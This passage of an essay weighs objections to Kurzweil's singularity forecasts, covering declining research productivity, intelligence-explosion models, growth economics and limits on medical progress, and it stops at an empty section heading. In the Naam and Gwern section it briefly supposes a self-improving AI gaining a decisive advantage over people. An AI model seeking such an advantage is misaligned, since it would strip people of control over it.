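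Conversable Economist's *Is It Getting Harder for Research to Boost Productivity?* (2020) describes how Bloom and colleagues make the same comparison for the whole American economy. They use total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given quantity of labour and capital. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has fallen by a little under half, which makes research productivity about 41 times lower. Research productivity has also fallen in farming and drug discovery. In developed countries, spending on agricultural research rose by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

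These figures take constant percentage growth as the standard. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why that should be the benchmark, and for chips the choice matters enormously, because each extra transistor got far easier to add even as each doubling got harder. A density that doubles every two years rises about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. With 18 times as many researchers, each was adding about 160,000 times as many transistors per chip each year in 2014 as in 1971.

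### The condition for acceleration

Let A be the level of a technology, S the research effort going into it, and g its growth rate. The finding of Bloom and colleagues can then take the form

g = a · S · A^(−β)

where a is a constant and β measures how quickly research gets harder as the technology improves. If β is 0, the same effort always buys the same percentage growth. If β is 1, each doubling takes twice as much effort as the one before.

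For chips, research productivity fell 18-fold over 43 years, or about 6.7 percent a year, while density grew about 35 percent a year (both continuous rates). Dividing the rate of decline by the rate of growth gives β ≈ 0.2, which is the paper's estimate. For the whole economy, research productivity fell about 5 percent a year, but productivity grew much more slowly than chip density, so the estimate is higher, at β ≈ 3.1.

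As long as people do the research, steady growth requires more and more researchers. If price-performance gets harder to improve at the same rate as chip density, research effort must double for every five doublings of price-performance. Kurzweil's forecast needs forty doublings between 2005 and 2045, which would require 2^(0.2 × 40) = 256 times as much research effort at the end as at the start. The industry could hardly recruit that many engineers, so his forecast depends on machines doing much of the work.

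Now let machines supply all of it, in proportion to how good the technology is, so that S = cA for some constant c. Substituting this gives

g = a · c · A^(1−β)

Growth accelerates if β is below 1, stays exponential if β equals 1, and slows if β is above 1. This is because each doubling of A doubles the research effort available, while the next doubling takes 2^β times as much effort as the last. That factor is about 1.15 for chips and 8.6 for the whole economy.

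The table gives the length of successive doublings in years. The first takes two years in every column, so that only β differs.

| Doubling | Chips (β = 0.2) | Threshold (β = 1) | Whole economy (β = 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 1.1 | 2 | 8.6 |
| 3rd | 0.7 | 2 | 37 |
| 4th | 0.4 | 2 | 158 |
| 5th | 0.2 | 2 | 676 |

In the chip column, infinitely many doublings would fit into 4.7 years. Physical limits would take effect long before that, but the table shows that "ideas are getting harder to find" does not by itself rule out accelerating progress. Kurzweil's simplest model from 2001, in which knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, has β = 1 and is exactly at the threshold. It already allows each doubling to require twice as much research as the one before, and it accelerates only because he adds a growing budget.

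The two estimates are also in different units. If the usefulness of a chip rose only as the fifteenth root of its transistor count, a β of 0.2 for transistors would become about 3 for usefulness, close to the figure for the economy. Acceleration depends on how much extra research a better machine can do, which a transistor count doesn't measure.

### Thorstad's doubts about explosive growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues against Good's intelligence explosion. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but gives five reasons to doubt the growth that is supposed to follow.

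- Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and sustained growth this fast would be extraordinary.
- Good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, where the easy fish go first whoever holds the rod.
- A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's steps become much faster and the rest do not, the algorithm can run at most ten times faster.
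- Physical limits slow growth. The best circuits already use transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip plants cost billions of dollars.
- Intelligence rises more slowly than the computing power behind it.

Under the first reason, believers bear the burden of proof, and Thorstad argues that two leading defences fail to meet it. Chalmers holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is that Alan Turing, who was somewhat more able than the average person, designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. A single observation from the start of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available, can't establish that the relation holds through many rounds of self-improvement.

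The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculates how fast a system's intelligence grows by dividing the design effort applied to it by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. In one of his models, recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, and intelligence goes to infinity in 18 months. Bostrom bases this model on Moore's law, which he assumes took roughly constant effort to sustain. Thorstad replies that the effort rose 18-fold, and concludes that, with this correction, the history would not support even exponential growth.

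The correction is right, but it doesn't help Thorstad much. Bostrom counts effort per unit, whereas the 18-fold figure measures effort per doubling. With β = 0.2, the effort per additional transistor still fell almost as steeply as Bostrom assumed, and the formula still gives runaway growth. Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends on his fifth reason.

He offers two kinds of evidence for this. The transistor count of leading chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, reports the same pattern in chess, where ratings rose almost linearly for over thirty years while hardware and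 algorithms improved exponentially.

Chess ratings, however, are a poor unit for this purpose. On the Elo scale, a lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64 percent, and every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so linear growth in Elo points is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Whether progress looks linear or explosive depends on the scale, and no one has a natural scale for intelligence.

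The fifth reason can also be answered. Even if each machine is only slightly cleverer than the last, software that needs half the computing power lets the same hardware run twice as many copies. Research effort can then rise in proportion, minus whatever the copies waste by duplicating one another's work. This is a weaker answer to the bottleneck argument, since a thousand copies may all have to wait for the same experiment. But even if a bottleneck limited the speed-up to tenfold, a decade of research could still be done each year.

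### Naam's sums and Gwern's reply

Ramez Naam, a science-fiction writer who taught at Singularity University, argued in early 2014 against the idea of a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves itself to godlike intelligence almost at once. He expected a self-improving AI's progress to slow because most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. Chemists have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s, but they can still exactly simulate only the smallest molecules. Even the fastest approximate methods need four times as much computation to simulate a molecule twice the size.

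In the updated version of *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam supposes that designing intelligence is a problem of this kind. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could make a successor 40 percent more intelligent than itself, which could make one 19 percent more intelligent still. The gains keep shrinking and stop once the AI has doubled its intelligence.

The ceiling comes from assuming that each machine has a fixed time to work and must design its successor from scratch. The next table compares this with a machine that starts from the existing design and has to do only the additional work. In both columns, the total difficulty of designing a machine is the square of its intelligence, and the original team has intelligence 1.

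| Generation | From scratch | From the existing design |
|---|---|---|
| Team | 1 | 1 |
| 1st AI | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd AI | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 3rd AI | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| 4th AI | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| 5th AI | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| Limit | 4 | none |

The percentage gains shrink in both columns, so Naam is right that squared difficulty (β = 2) gives no takeoff. But when each machine builds on the last, intelligence keeps rising by a little over one unit per generation, with no ceiling.

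The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, found a different fault in the original wording, in which the AI could design only a successor 70 percent as intelligent as itself. Gwern points out that the AI could do better by copying itself, but mainly objects that Naam holds resources fixed. If each step takes more computing than the last, a capable AI can acquire more computing, and nobody has come near the limits of what is available on Earth.

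Gwern also argues that theorems about difficulty usually concern exact answers in the worst case, which practical work rarely needs. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities, known as the travelling salesman problem, is a standard example of an intractable problem, but by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.05 percent longer than the shortest possible. AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein structures without calculating the exact physics, later largely solved protein folding, one of Naam's examples of a hard problem.

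Small gains in ability can also have large effects. Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating was about 2882, and the best program of 2016 was rated about 3358, which gives the program an expected score of 94 percent per game. Gwern calculates that it would win 99.8 percent of five-game matches, treating the expected score as a chance of winning and so ignoring draws. Similarly, humans have 113 times as many neurons as cats and are arguably not 113 times as clever, but their greater intelligence has let them remake the planet.

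This is a good reply to anyone who concludes that AI will never matter much because each advance is much harder than the last, but it is weaker against Naam, who was arguing about speed and thought digital minds would be "a big deal". An AI could gain a decisive advantage over people even if it improved more slowly each year, but Kurzweil's dates would still be wrong.

Naam's other example was Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors. This loop has run for decades without the doubling time shrinking dramatically. With β = 0.2, progress should have accelerated if better chips had added research effort in proportion to their power. It didn't, so people must have remained the scarce input. Intel's history is therefore good evidence about computer-assisted research but poor evidence about research that computers do alone.

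### Estimates for AI research

Hertling (2014), in *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, answered Naam by comparing the question to the Drake equation for extraterrestrial civilisations, a chain of factors whose values nobody knows precisely. For AI research, the factor that matters most is the β of software. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* describes a loop in which better software lets the same chips do more, which allows more software research, which produces better software. If the return to research is above a certain threshold, the doublings speed up; otherwise they slow down and stop. Even above the threshold, returns eventually worsen, and the doublings then slow down and stop too.

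Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, writing for the research organisation Forethought in 2025, estimated how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Their estimates range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2. This number is roughly 1/β in the notation above, so their β ranges from 0.3 to 2.5, with a middle value of 0.8. They gave full automation about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten.

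Such estimates don't settle whether the need to run experiments would slow machine researchers down. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, also in 2025, used data from leading AI companies to study how well researchers can substitute for computing power. In one version of their model, the two were good substitutes, so extra machine researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. In another version, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, they were poor substitutes, and extra researchers would mostly have to wait for computing power.

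The timing of Kurzweil's last step depends heavily on which estimate is right. He allows sixteen years, from 2029 to 2045, for a millionfold increase, which is about twenty doublings. If machines do all the research and the first doubling takes a year, the middle estimate implies that each doubling takes about 11 percent less time than the one before, and all twenty take a little over eight years. Under the same assumptions, at the pessimistic end of the range, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, and sixteen years would bring only three. This calculation favors Kurzweil because it treats software efficiency as if it were intelligence and ignores any limit on how efficient software can become.

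Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* says the same loop could produce a temporary speed-up, or one that multiplies the pace of progress by a fixed amount. It warns that even this could be dangerous if AI capabilities advanced faster than safety research and society's ability to respond. Such a speed-up would fall far short of Kurzweil's millionfold increase but would still give people very little time to adjust.

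## The objection that fast computing need not transform the economy

Even if machines speed up research as much as Kurzweil hopes, people will still need food, housing, transport and care. Many economists doubt that cheap computing can supply much of this. They argue that as computers improve, people spend more of their money on what computers can't do, and the economy grows only as fast as those other things allow. The objection is weaker if computing can easily replace those other things.

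### Quiggin's two readings of Moore's law

In *Singularity draft review*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) noted that Kurzweil's book had taken six weeks to reach him from America, as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship. A reader replied that publishing contracts caused the delay, which is a different kind of bottleneck. Quiggin thought technological change outside computing had become very slow. He wrote that Americans spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier, and that nothing in recent biotechnology had mattered as much as penicillin or the Pill.

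He did take Moore's law seriously. A doubling every two years means a thousandfold improvement in twenty years, and he saw two very different possible outcomes. Computers might go on doing mostly the same jobs at almost no cost, in which case computing would add less and less to growth and the rest of the economy would carry on as before. Or digital methods might keep displacing older ones, as they had in photography and music, until much of the economy improved as fast as chips. He estimated that progress in communications had jumped from 4 or 5 percent a year to 70 percent around 1990. (Going from a 2,400-bit modem to one-megabit broadband in fifteen years works out nearer 50 percent.) A few years of such growth across the economy would upset most economic calculations, even if it fell short of Kurzweil's Singularity.

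The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, which is roughly the percentage increase in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1 percent. As computing gets cheaper, total spending on it rises if the elasticity is above one and falls if it is below one. In a post from the previous week, *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), Quiggin pointed out that growth stays at its usual 3 percent or so only if the elasticity is very close to one. He thought it was slightly above one at the time.

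He also suggested why the economy might stay on the knife-edge. In weather forecasting and some other problems, each equal improvement takes several times as much computing as the last. Suppose every doubling of computing power adds the same amount to its value, so that C units are worth b · log C. An extra unit is then worth b/C. People buy until this equals the price p, so their total spending, pC, is b whatever the price. If Thorstad's examples of linear gains from exponential increases in computing power are typical, the economy would stay on the knife-edge.

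Quiggin concluded that the Singularity was still science fiction. But he thought even a small chance that computing would spread through most of the economy was worth planning for.

### How a fast-growing sector can shrink

An economy's growth rate is the average of its sectors' growth rates, weighted by their shares of spending. If computing has a share w and grows at rate g₁, and everything else grows at rate g₂, then

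g = w · g₁ + (1 − w) · g₂

In the following example, computing starts with 5 percent of spending. Its price relative to everything else halves every two years, and productivity in the rest of the economy rises by 1 percent a year. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily people switch to whatever has become relatively cheaper. With an elasticity of 0.5 they switch a little, and with 1.5 they switch a lot. (Growth rates compound continuously.)

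| Year | Computing's share (0.5) | Total growth (0.5) | Computing's share (1.5) | Total growth (1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 2.7% | 5% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 23% | 9% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 1.1% | 63% | 23% |
| 30 | 0.03% | 1.0% | 91% | 32% |

Computers improve equally fast in both cases. If people can't easily use computing in place of other things, its rapid improvement makes it a negligible part of the economy, and growth falls to the 1 percent rate of everything else. If they can, computing comes to dominate the economy, and growth approaches computing's own rate.

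The low-elasticity case also threatens Kurzweil's forecast for computing itself, because chip makers pay for research out of sales. If research effort has to double for every five doublings of price-performance, as estimated earlier, the ten doublings in the first twenty years would take four times as much research. The industry would have to fund that research from a share of spending about one-thirtieth as large as at the start.

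The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) applies the same weighting to AI. Manufacturing, law and banking make up roughly 20 percent of the American and British economies, so doubling their productivity would raise total output by only 20 percent. But if the doubling took ten years, it would add about 1.8 percentage points a year and nearly double today's American growth rate of 2 percent. The estimate leaves out any gains in construction, hospitality or care, where, according to the article, AI is likely to have little effect.

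### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching singularity in American economic statistics. His paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) starts from the observation that "the economy does not run on bits alone", since production also takes labour, energy and materials. He published the final version in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in 2021.

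Nordhaus separates what consumers buy from how firms produce it. If consumers shift their spending toward digital goods, growth can rise to the rate at which those goods improve, but no further. Growth can rise without limit only if firms can replace labour with "information capital", such as computers and software. His model is

Y = F(AK, L)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is the efficiency of capital, which rises at a constant rate h. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour stays above one, workers' share of income shrinks toward zero and growth approaches

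g = h + s · Y/K

where s is the share of output that people invest. Y/K itself grows at rate h, so growth keeps accelerating. Output then follows a double exponential, like Kurzweil's curve for computing. In Nordhaus's simulation, with efficiency rising by 10 percent a year and an elasticity of 1.25, growth goes off the chart after about 70 years. Wages also rise ever faster, even though workers get a vanishing share of the total.

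He first checked consumer spending in 89 categories going back to 1929. People tended to spend a slightly smaller share of their money on the goods whose prices fell fastest, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Digital goods as a group gained share, but he found no consistent pattern of elastic demand for them. He then applied six tests to production.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
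|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above one) | The elasticity is close to one | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | The share has risen by almost half a point a year since 2000 | Positive, about 100 years away |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
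| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | It is rising, although the share of computer equipment fell recently | Positive, over 100 years away |
| Productivity surges outside information technology, where official figures might be missing its benefits | There is no broad surge | Negative |

Nordhaus counts growth above 20 percent a year as a singularity, and his model predicts one when capital's share of income reaches about 80 percent. If the recent trend continues, that would happen around 2100, give or take twenty years.

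The tests are good evidence that no such acceleration had begun by 2014, but weaker evidence about when one might begin. Nordhaus extends current trends in a straight line, although capital accumulates faster and faster in his own model. He also sees no reason for the elasticity to stay constant, and his example of aircraft pilots suggests how suddenly it could change. Going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none removes the need for pilots. We can't judge how close that last step is from statistics collected while every airliner has a pilot.

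### Slow productivity growth and slow adoption

Some of Nordhaus's productivity figures come from Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), Gordon argued that the great inventions of the century after 1870, such as electric light, running water and the car, changed more of daily life than computers have. A household can get running water only once. Computers raised productivity growth from the mid-1990s, but only for about a decade.

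Gordon's history supports Quiggin's complaint about cars and medicine. It is a weaker guide to AI, because the computers of the 1990s helped with a limited range of tasks and could not learn new ones from examples. Still, American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, even as electricity, semiconductors and the Internet arrived. Anyone who expects AI to change that rate has to explain why AI differs from those earlier technologies.

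In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give another reason to expect slow change. They distinguish three stages: inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and spreading those products through the economy. Organisations have to change their habits and rules before they benefit much, and they move especially slowly where mistakes can kill people. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they first had to redesign their factories.

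Kurzweil argued in 2005 that people take up each new communications technology faster than the last. This is true of telephones, mobile phones and the web, but buying a phone is much easier than reorganising a hospital. A better reply is that sufficiently capable AI could help with the reorganising by learning a firm's existing procedures, as a new employee does, so the firm would have less to redesign. That reply assumes AI can already do most of the work that people find hard to automate.

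### If machines could do all the work

Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, a 2021 report by Tom Davidson, considers whether AI could make world output grow by more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the present rate. His argument resembles Alexander's about population. If AI could replace labour generally, people could use extra output to build more machine workers, which would restart the loop between wealth and new ideas that stopped when population growth slowed. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra estimated about a 50 percent chance that AI with effects on roughly this scale would arrive by 2050, and an 80 percent chance by 2100. Davidson found no strong economic reason to dismiss such estimates.

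In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed nine arguments against the idea that AI will cause explosive economic growth. They concluded that such growth is plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labour, but that high confidence in it isn't justified. The main uncertainties were regulation, physical bottlenecks and the pace of automation.

Nordhaus's limiting formula shows how long such an economy might take to reach 30 percent annual growth. Suppose people invest a fifth of output, annual output is a third of the capital stock, and capital becomes 10 percent more efficient each year. Growth is about 17 percent when machines first become able to do all work. It reaches 30 percent about eleven years later, when annual output equals the capital stock. If 5 percent of capital wears out each year, this takes about thirteen years. If machines could do all work by 2030, growth would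 therefore pass 30 percent in the early 2040s, before Kurzweil's date for the singularity. However, the calculation assumes that roads and buildings improve as fast as all other capital, and Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 covers only intellectual tasks.

Charles Jones, one of the economists who measured the decline in research productivity, takes a position between the two sides. In *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Jones (2026) compares the economy to a chain whose weakest links are the tasks that people still do. He expects these tasks to slow AI's effects over the next few decades without preventing them. If AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links, he thinks growth could exceed 5 percent a year.

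The next table gives a simple version of this idea, in which every unit of output needs a fixed amount of every task, machines do their share for free, and displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks. If machines do a fraction a of the tasks, output per worker rises by a factor of 1/(1 − a).

| Tasks automated | Output per worker | Extra growth a year, if automation takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|
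| 20% | 1.25 times | 0.7% |
| 50% | 2 times | 2.3% |
| 90% | 10 times | 8% |
| 99% | 100 times | 17% |
| 100% | no limit | no limit |

Going from 90 to 99 percent of tasks automated multiplies output by ten, as much as automating the first 90 percent did. We should therefore expect modest growth figures both if AI stalls halfway and if it is on its way to doing everything. Growth also depends on speed. Automating half of all tasks in four years instead of thirty would add 19 percent a year to output, but only until the automation ended.

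### What economists and AI companies expect

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that growth theory allows an explosion, but they don't expect one soon. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they recommend first asking how rich people will be in fifteen years, and only then choosing a growth rate. The table applies this approach to several predictions. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, Sholto Douglas is a researcher there, and Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote the essay "Situational Awareness". The official projections are from *AI's phony war?*, which also cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI could add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

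| Source of the prediction | Growth a year | Size of the economy after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office and Federal Reserve | under 2% | about 1.3 times |
| Moll and Imas's baseline | 4–5% | 1.8–2.1 times |
| Amodei | 10–15% | 4–8 times |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% | 51 times |
| Douglas | 100% | 32,768 times |

Moll and Imas say that double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years would require five things at once:

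- Firms automate quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the goods and services that machines produce.
- Someone has the money to buy the extra output, and firms invest to make it.
- AI doesn't cause cyber incidents that destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research and so speeds up technology itself.

They have bet that American output per person won't grow by 15 percent or more in any year through 2033. Even so, their baseline of 4 to 5 percent growth is at least double the present rate.

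The second condition raises the problem of substitution again. In Patel's interview *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas says that some goods, such as ballet, will stay scarce because people are paying partly for a human being to be involved. If people spend a growing share of their income on these goods, growth will slow as it did in the low-elasticity example, however productive machines become.

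A shortage of buyers could also discourage innovation. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a working paper for the Bank for International Settlements, argues that large-scale automation would shift output from consumption to investment. AI companies might then have too small a consumer market to earn a return on further innovation.

The fifth condition may be the closest to being met. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports that METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of a recent acceleration in AI progress at Anthropic. Such an acceleration could happen in one industry long before it affects farms or care homes.

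*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to give some idea of how an economic explosion would appear in the statistics. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, growth reaches 15 percent a year, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. Capital's share would have to rise by nearly four percentage points a year from 2026, about eight times as fast as the trend Nordhaus found, so his third test should give a clear warning.

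Anthropic's research institute published these scenarios. Jones is on leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic, and Imas works for Google DeepMind, so doubts about very fast growth also come from people employed by AI companies.

Reading this debate reminded Quiggin that he had sketched the relevant analysis in a 2005 review, which he republished in October as *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin 2026). Its subtitle jokes that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is always twenty years away. In November he returned to elasticity in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin 2026), asking whether demand for AI tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for, will grow fast enough to repay investment in data centres. The Korea Times puts the cost of the AI build-out at $2.4 trillion, so even a 10 percent return would require $240 billion in profit each year.

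Quiggin says that information technology's share of the economy has stayed broadly constant for decades. He thinks AI is slightly more likely to transform fields such as coding and mathematics, leaving others largely unaffected, than to take over the economy. He links to a chart of flattening token spending. Spending stays flat as prices fall when the elasticity is one, which is Quiggin's knife-edge case. AI will remain there if the pattern lasts, but one chart covers too short a time to establish that, especially while firms are still working out how to use AI.

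All these forecasts treat growth in gross domestic product (GDP) as the sign of a transformation. Trammell, in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that GDP is a poor way to compare possible futures because we should often prefer a technology path with slower GDP growth, even though people generally live better in countries with higher GDP and in later decades. Kurzweil's prediction for 2045 is about what people will be able to think and how long they will live, and these could change enormously while the economy grew by 4 percent a year.

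## The objection that biology does not keep pace with computing

People could live far longer and think far better without any jump in GDP, but only if medicine and neuroscience advance as fast as Kurzweil expects, and many biologists doubt that they can. Faster computers shorten the analysis of an experiment, but not the time cells need to grow or patients need to get better or worse. This objection applies to Kurzweil's predictions that people will live much longer and merge with machines, but not to his forecast of human-level AI by 2029, which doesn't require living tissue.

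### Kurzweil's dates for medicine and the brain

Fortune quotes Kurzweil as saying that "everything is ultimately becoming information technology". He argues that once researchers can decode and reverse-engineer DNA, medicine will improve at the pace of computing. He points to the Human Genome Project, which had finished 1 percent of its work after seven years. Critics called it hopeless, but an amount that doubles every year grows from 1 percent to more than 100 percent in seven years.

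Kurzweil expects medicine to reach longevity escape velocity, the point at which it adds more than a year of remaining life expectancy each year. People could still die in accidents then, but they would no longer get closer to dying of old age. According to Nautilus, his 2024 book gives the date as 2030 and suggests that the first person to live to 1,000 may already have been born. *Ray Kurzweil*, a collection of his recent remarks, gives it as "around 2032".

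Kurzweil's plans for the brain rely on robots the size of a blood cell. In Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, he says that medical nanorobots will perfect the immune system and, more importantly, connect the top layers of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, to a synthetic neocortex in the cloud. He expects this in the 2030s, and by the end of that decade he expects scanners to capture a brain in enough detail to copy a person's memories and personality into a computer, which he calls uploading.

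### Cheaper sequencing and dearer drugs

Kurzweil is right about the parts of biology that consist of reading or predicting information. The US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked how much its laboratories pay to sequence a human genome.

| Date | Cost per genome | Halving time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95 million | – |
| October 2007 | $7 million | 1.6 years |
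| January 2012 | $7,700 | 5 months |
| January 2015 | $4,000 | 3 years |
| October 2015 | $1,200 | 5 months |
| May 2022 | $525 | 5 years |

The cost of sequencing a genome fell far faster than the cost of computing after laboratories switched to a new kind of machine in 2008, but from 2012 to 2015 it only about halved. It dropped again in 2015 and has flattened since. Manufacturers now advertise genomes for $200 or less, though that price usually covers only the materials. Over the whole period, the cost has fallen faster than Moore's law would predict, but most of the decline came in two short bursts, so a forecast that extended the trend from 2012 would have been badly wrong.

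Predicting the shapes of proteins has sped up even more. Kurzweil told Science Friday that researchers had worked out about 170,000 shapes before AlphaFold 2 produced 200 million. A predicted shape helps a chemist choose a molecule to test, but the chemist can't tell from the shape whether the molecule will help a patient.

Drug development has become less efficient while computing has improved. Scannell and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, counted the new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. The number had halved about every nine years since 1950, a total fall of around 80-fold. They called this Eroom's law, from "Moore" spelled backwards. In a later essay for the OECD, Scannell points out that research tools became enormously more efficient over the same period.

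Scannell and his co-authors proposed several causes. Each new medicine has to improve on old ones that have become cheap, as if a new song could sell only if it was better than the Beatles. Regulators ask for more evidence than they used to. Companies spent freely in good years. They also came to rely on testing huge numbers of molecules against single proteins, and success in these tests was a poor guide to success in patients. The Beatles problem is much milder in computing. A patient whose cheap old pill controls their blood pressure has little use for a new one, whereas computer buyers have so far kept wanting faster chips.

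The poor tests may matter most. In a 2016 paper, Scannell and Jim Bosley modelled drug discovery as a search guided by an imperfect test. In their model, raising the correlation between the test and the result in patients by 0.1 could be worth as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many molecules. If they are right, companies lowered the already low cost of testing molecules while the accuracy of the tests, which decides whether the search succeeds, stayed the same or got worse.

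Pharmaceutical productivity may have stopped falling. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) covers the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 trials between 2012 and 2023. It finds some recent stabilisation, but at a cost of over $3.5 billion per new drug. In *Talking About Eroom's Law*, on a personal blog, tlint101 calculates about 0.4 approvals per billion dollars for 2012 to 2015 and a slight rise afterwards. Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* puts the industry's expected return on research at 7 percent in 2025, the third yearly improvement in a row, but attributes most of the recovery to a few obesity drugs. Because returns also depend on sales, a few very popular drugs can raise them without making discovery any easier. So far the industry has gone from a long decline to something like a plateau, whereas Kurzweil's timetable requires productivity to rise steeply.

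### Life expectancy since 1990

For most of the twentieth century, life expectancy in developed countries rose by about three years per decade. S. Jay Olshansky, who studies public health at the University of Illinois at Chicago, predicted in 1990 that this couldn't last. He and his colleagues returned to the question in a 2024 *Nature Aging* paper, "Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century".

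Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* describes a study of death rates and life expectancy from 1990 to 2019 in Japan, South Korea, Australia, France, Italy, Switzerland, Sweden and Spain, along with the United States and Hong Kong. Improvement slowed almost everywhere. South Korea and Hong Kong were exceptions, probably because they made their large gains later.

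The team also estimated what share of children born recently will reach 100. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* gives averages of 5.1 percent for girls and 1.8 percent for boys. Hong Kong had the highest figures, 12.8 and 4.4 percent, while the United States had 3.1 and 1.3 percent. From these estimates, the team inferred that survival to 100 is unlikely to exceed 15 percent for women and 5 percent for men unless medicine can markedly slow ageing itself. The American Federation for Aging Research (AFAR) quotes this ceiling.

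Olshansky also calculated that if the old pace had continued, about 6 percent of Japanese women would live to 150 and around one in five would pass 120. He hoped readers would find this ridiculous. But Kurzweil's forecast is more extreme, so the strangeness of these figures can't count as evidence against him.

A second study, *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025), followed generations instead of calendar years and used six forecasting methods on 23 rich countries. In the longest-lived countries, life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. At that pace, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. For people born between 1939 and 2000, the methods forecast gains of only 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, and no birth year reaches an average of 100.

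Over half of the slowdown came from children under five. Earlier generations gained most from the defeat of childhood infections, but so few children in rich countries now die that there is little left to gain from saving more of them. This is an S-curve of the kind Modis describes, with an obvious ceiling. We can learn little from it about old age, where further gains must come from. In Switzerland, people over 60 accounted for only 5 percent of the slowdown.

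Part of the recent slowdown may also be reversible. *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021* reports that gains slowed after 2011 in every country studied except Norway, as progress against heart disease and cancer weakened and body weight rose. Life expectancy still kept rising in Sweden and Denmark. The richest 1 percent of Americans already lived to 87 (men) and 89 (women) in 2014, well above the national average, so better use of existing medicine and healthier living could probably add some years.

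The main reply to Olshansky is that nobody was treating ageing during the years he studied. William Mair, who studies the molecular biology of ageing, makes this point in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024). He agrees that treating diseases one at a time, as doctors did, has not slowed ageing. But records of past deaths can't show whether a therapy aimed at ageing would work. Aubrey de Grey, a longtime advocate of such therapies, accepts the data but sees no basis for the word "implausible" in the title of Olshansky's paper. The paper acknowledges that its limits are "not brick walls".

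I think this reply answers the claim that there is a permanent ceiling, but Kurzweil still needs a breakthrough. The figures are still evidence against his claim that medicine is already on an exponential path. Sequencing costs fell more than a hundred-thousandfold from 2001, while life expectancy rose more slowly than before over much the same period.

### How fast death rates would have to fall

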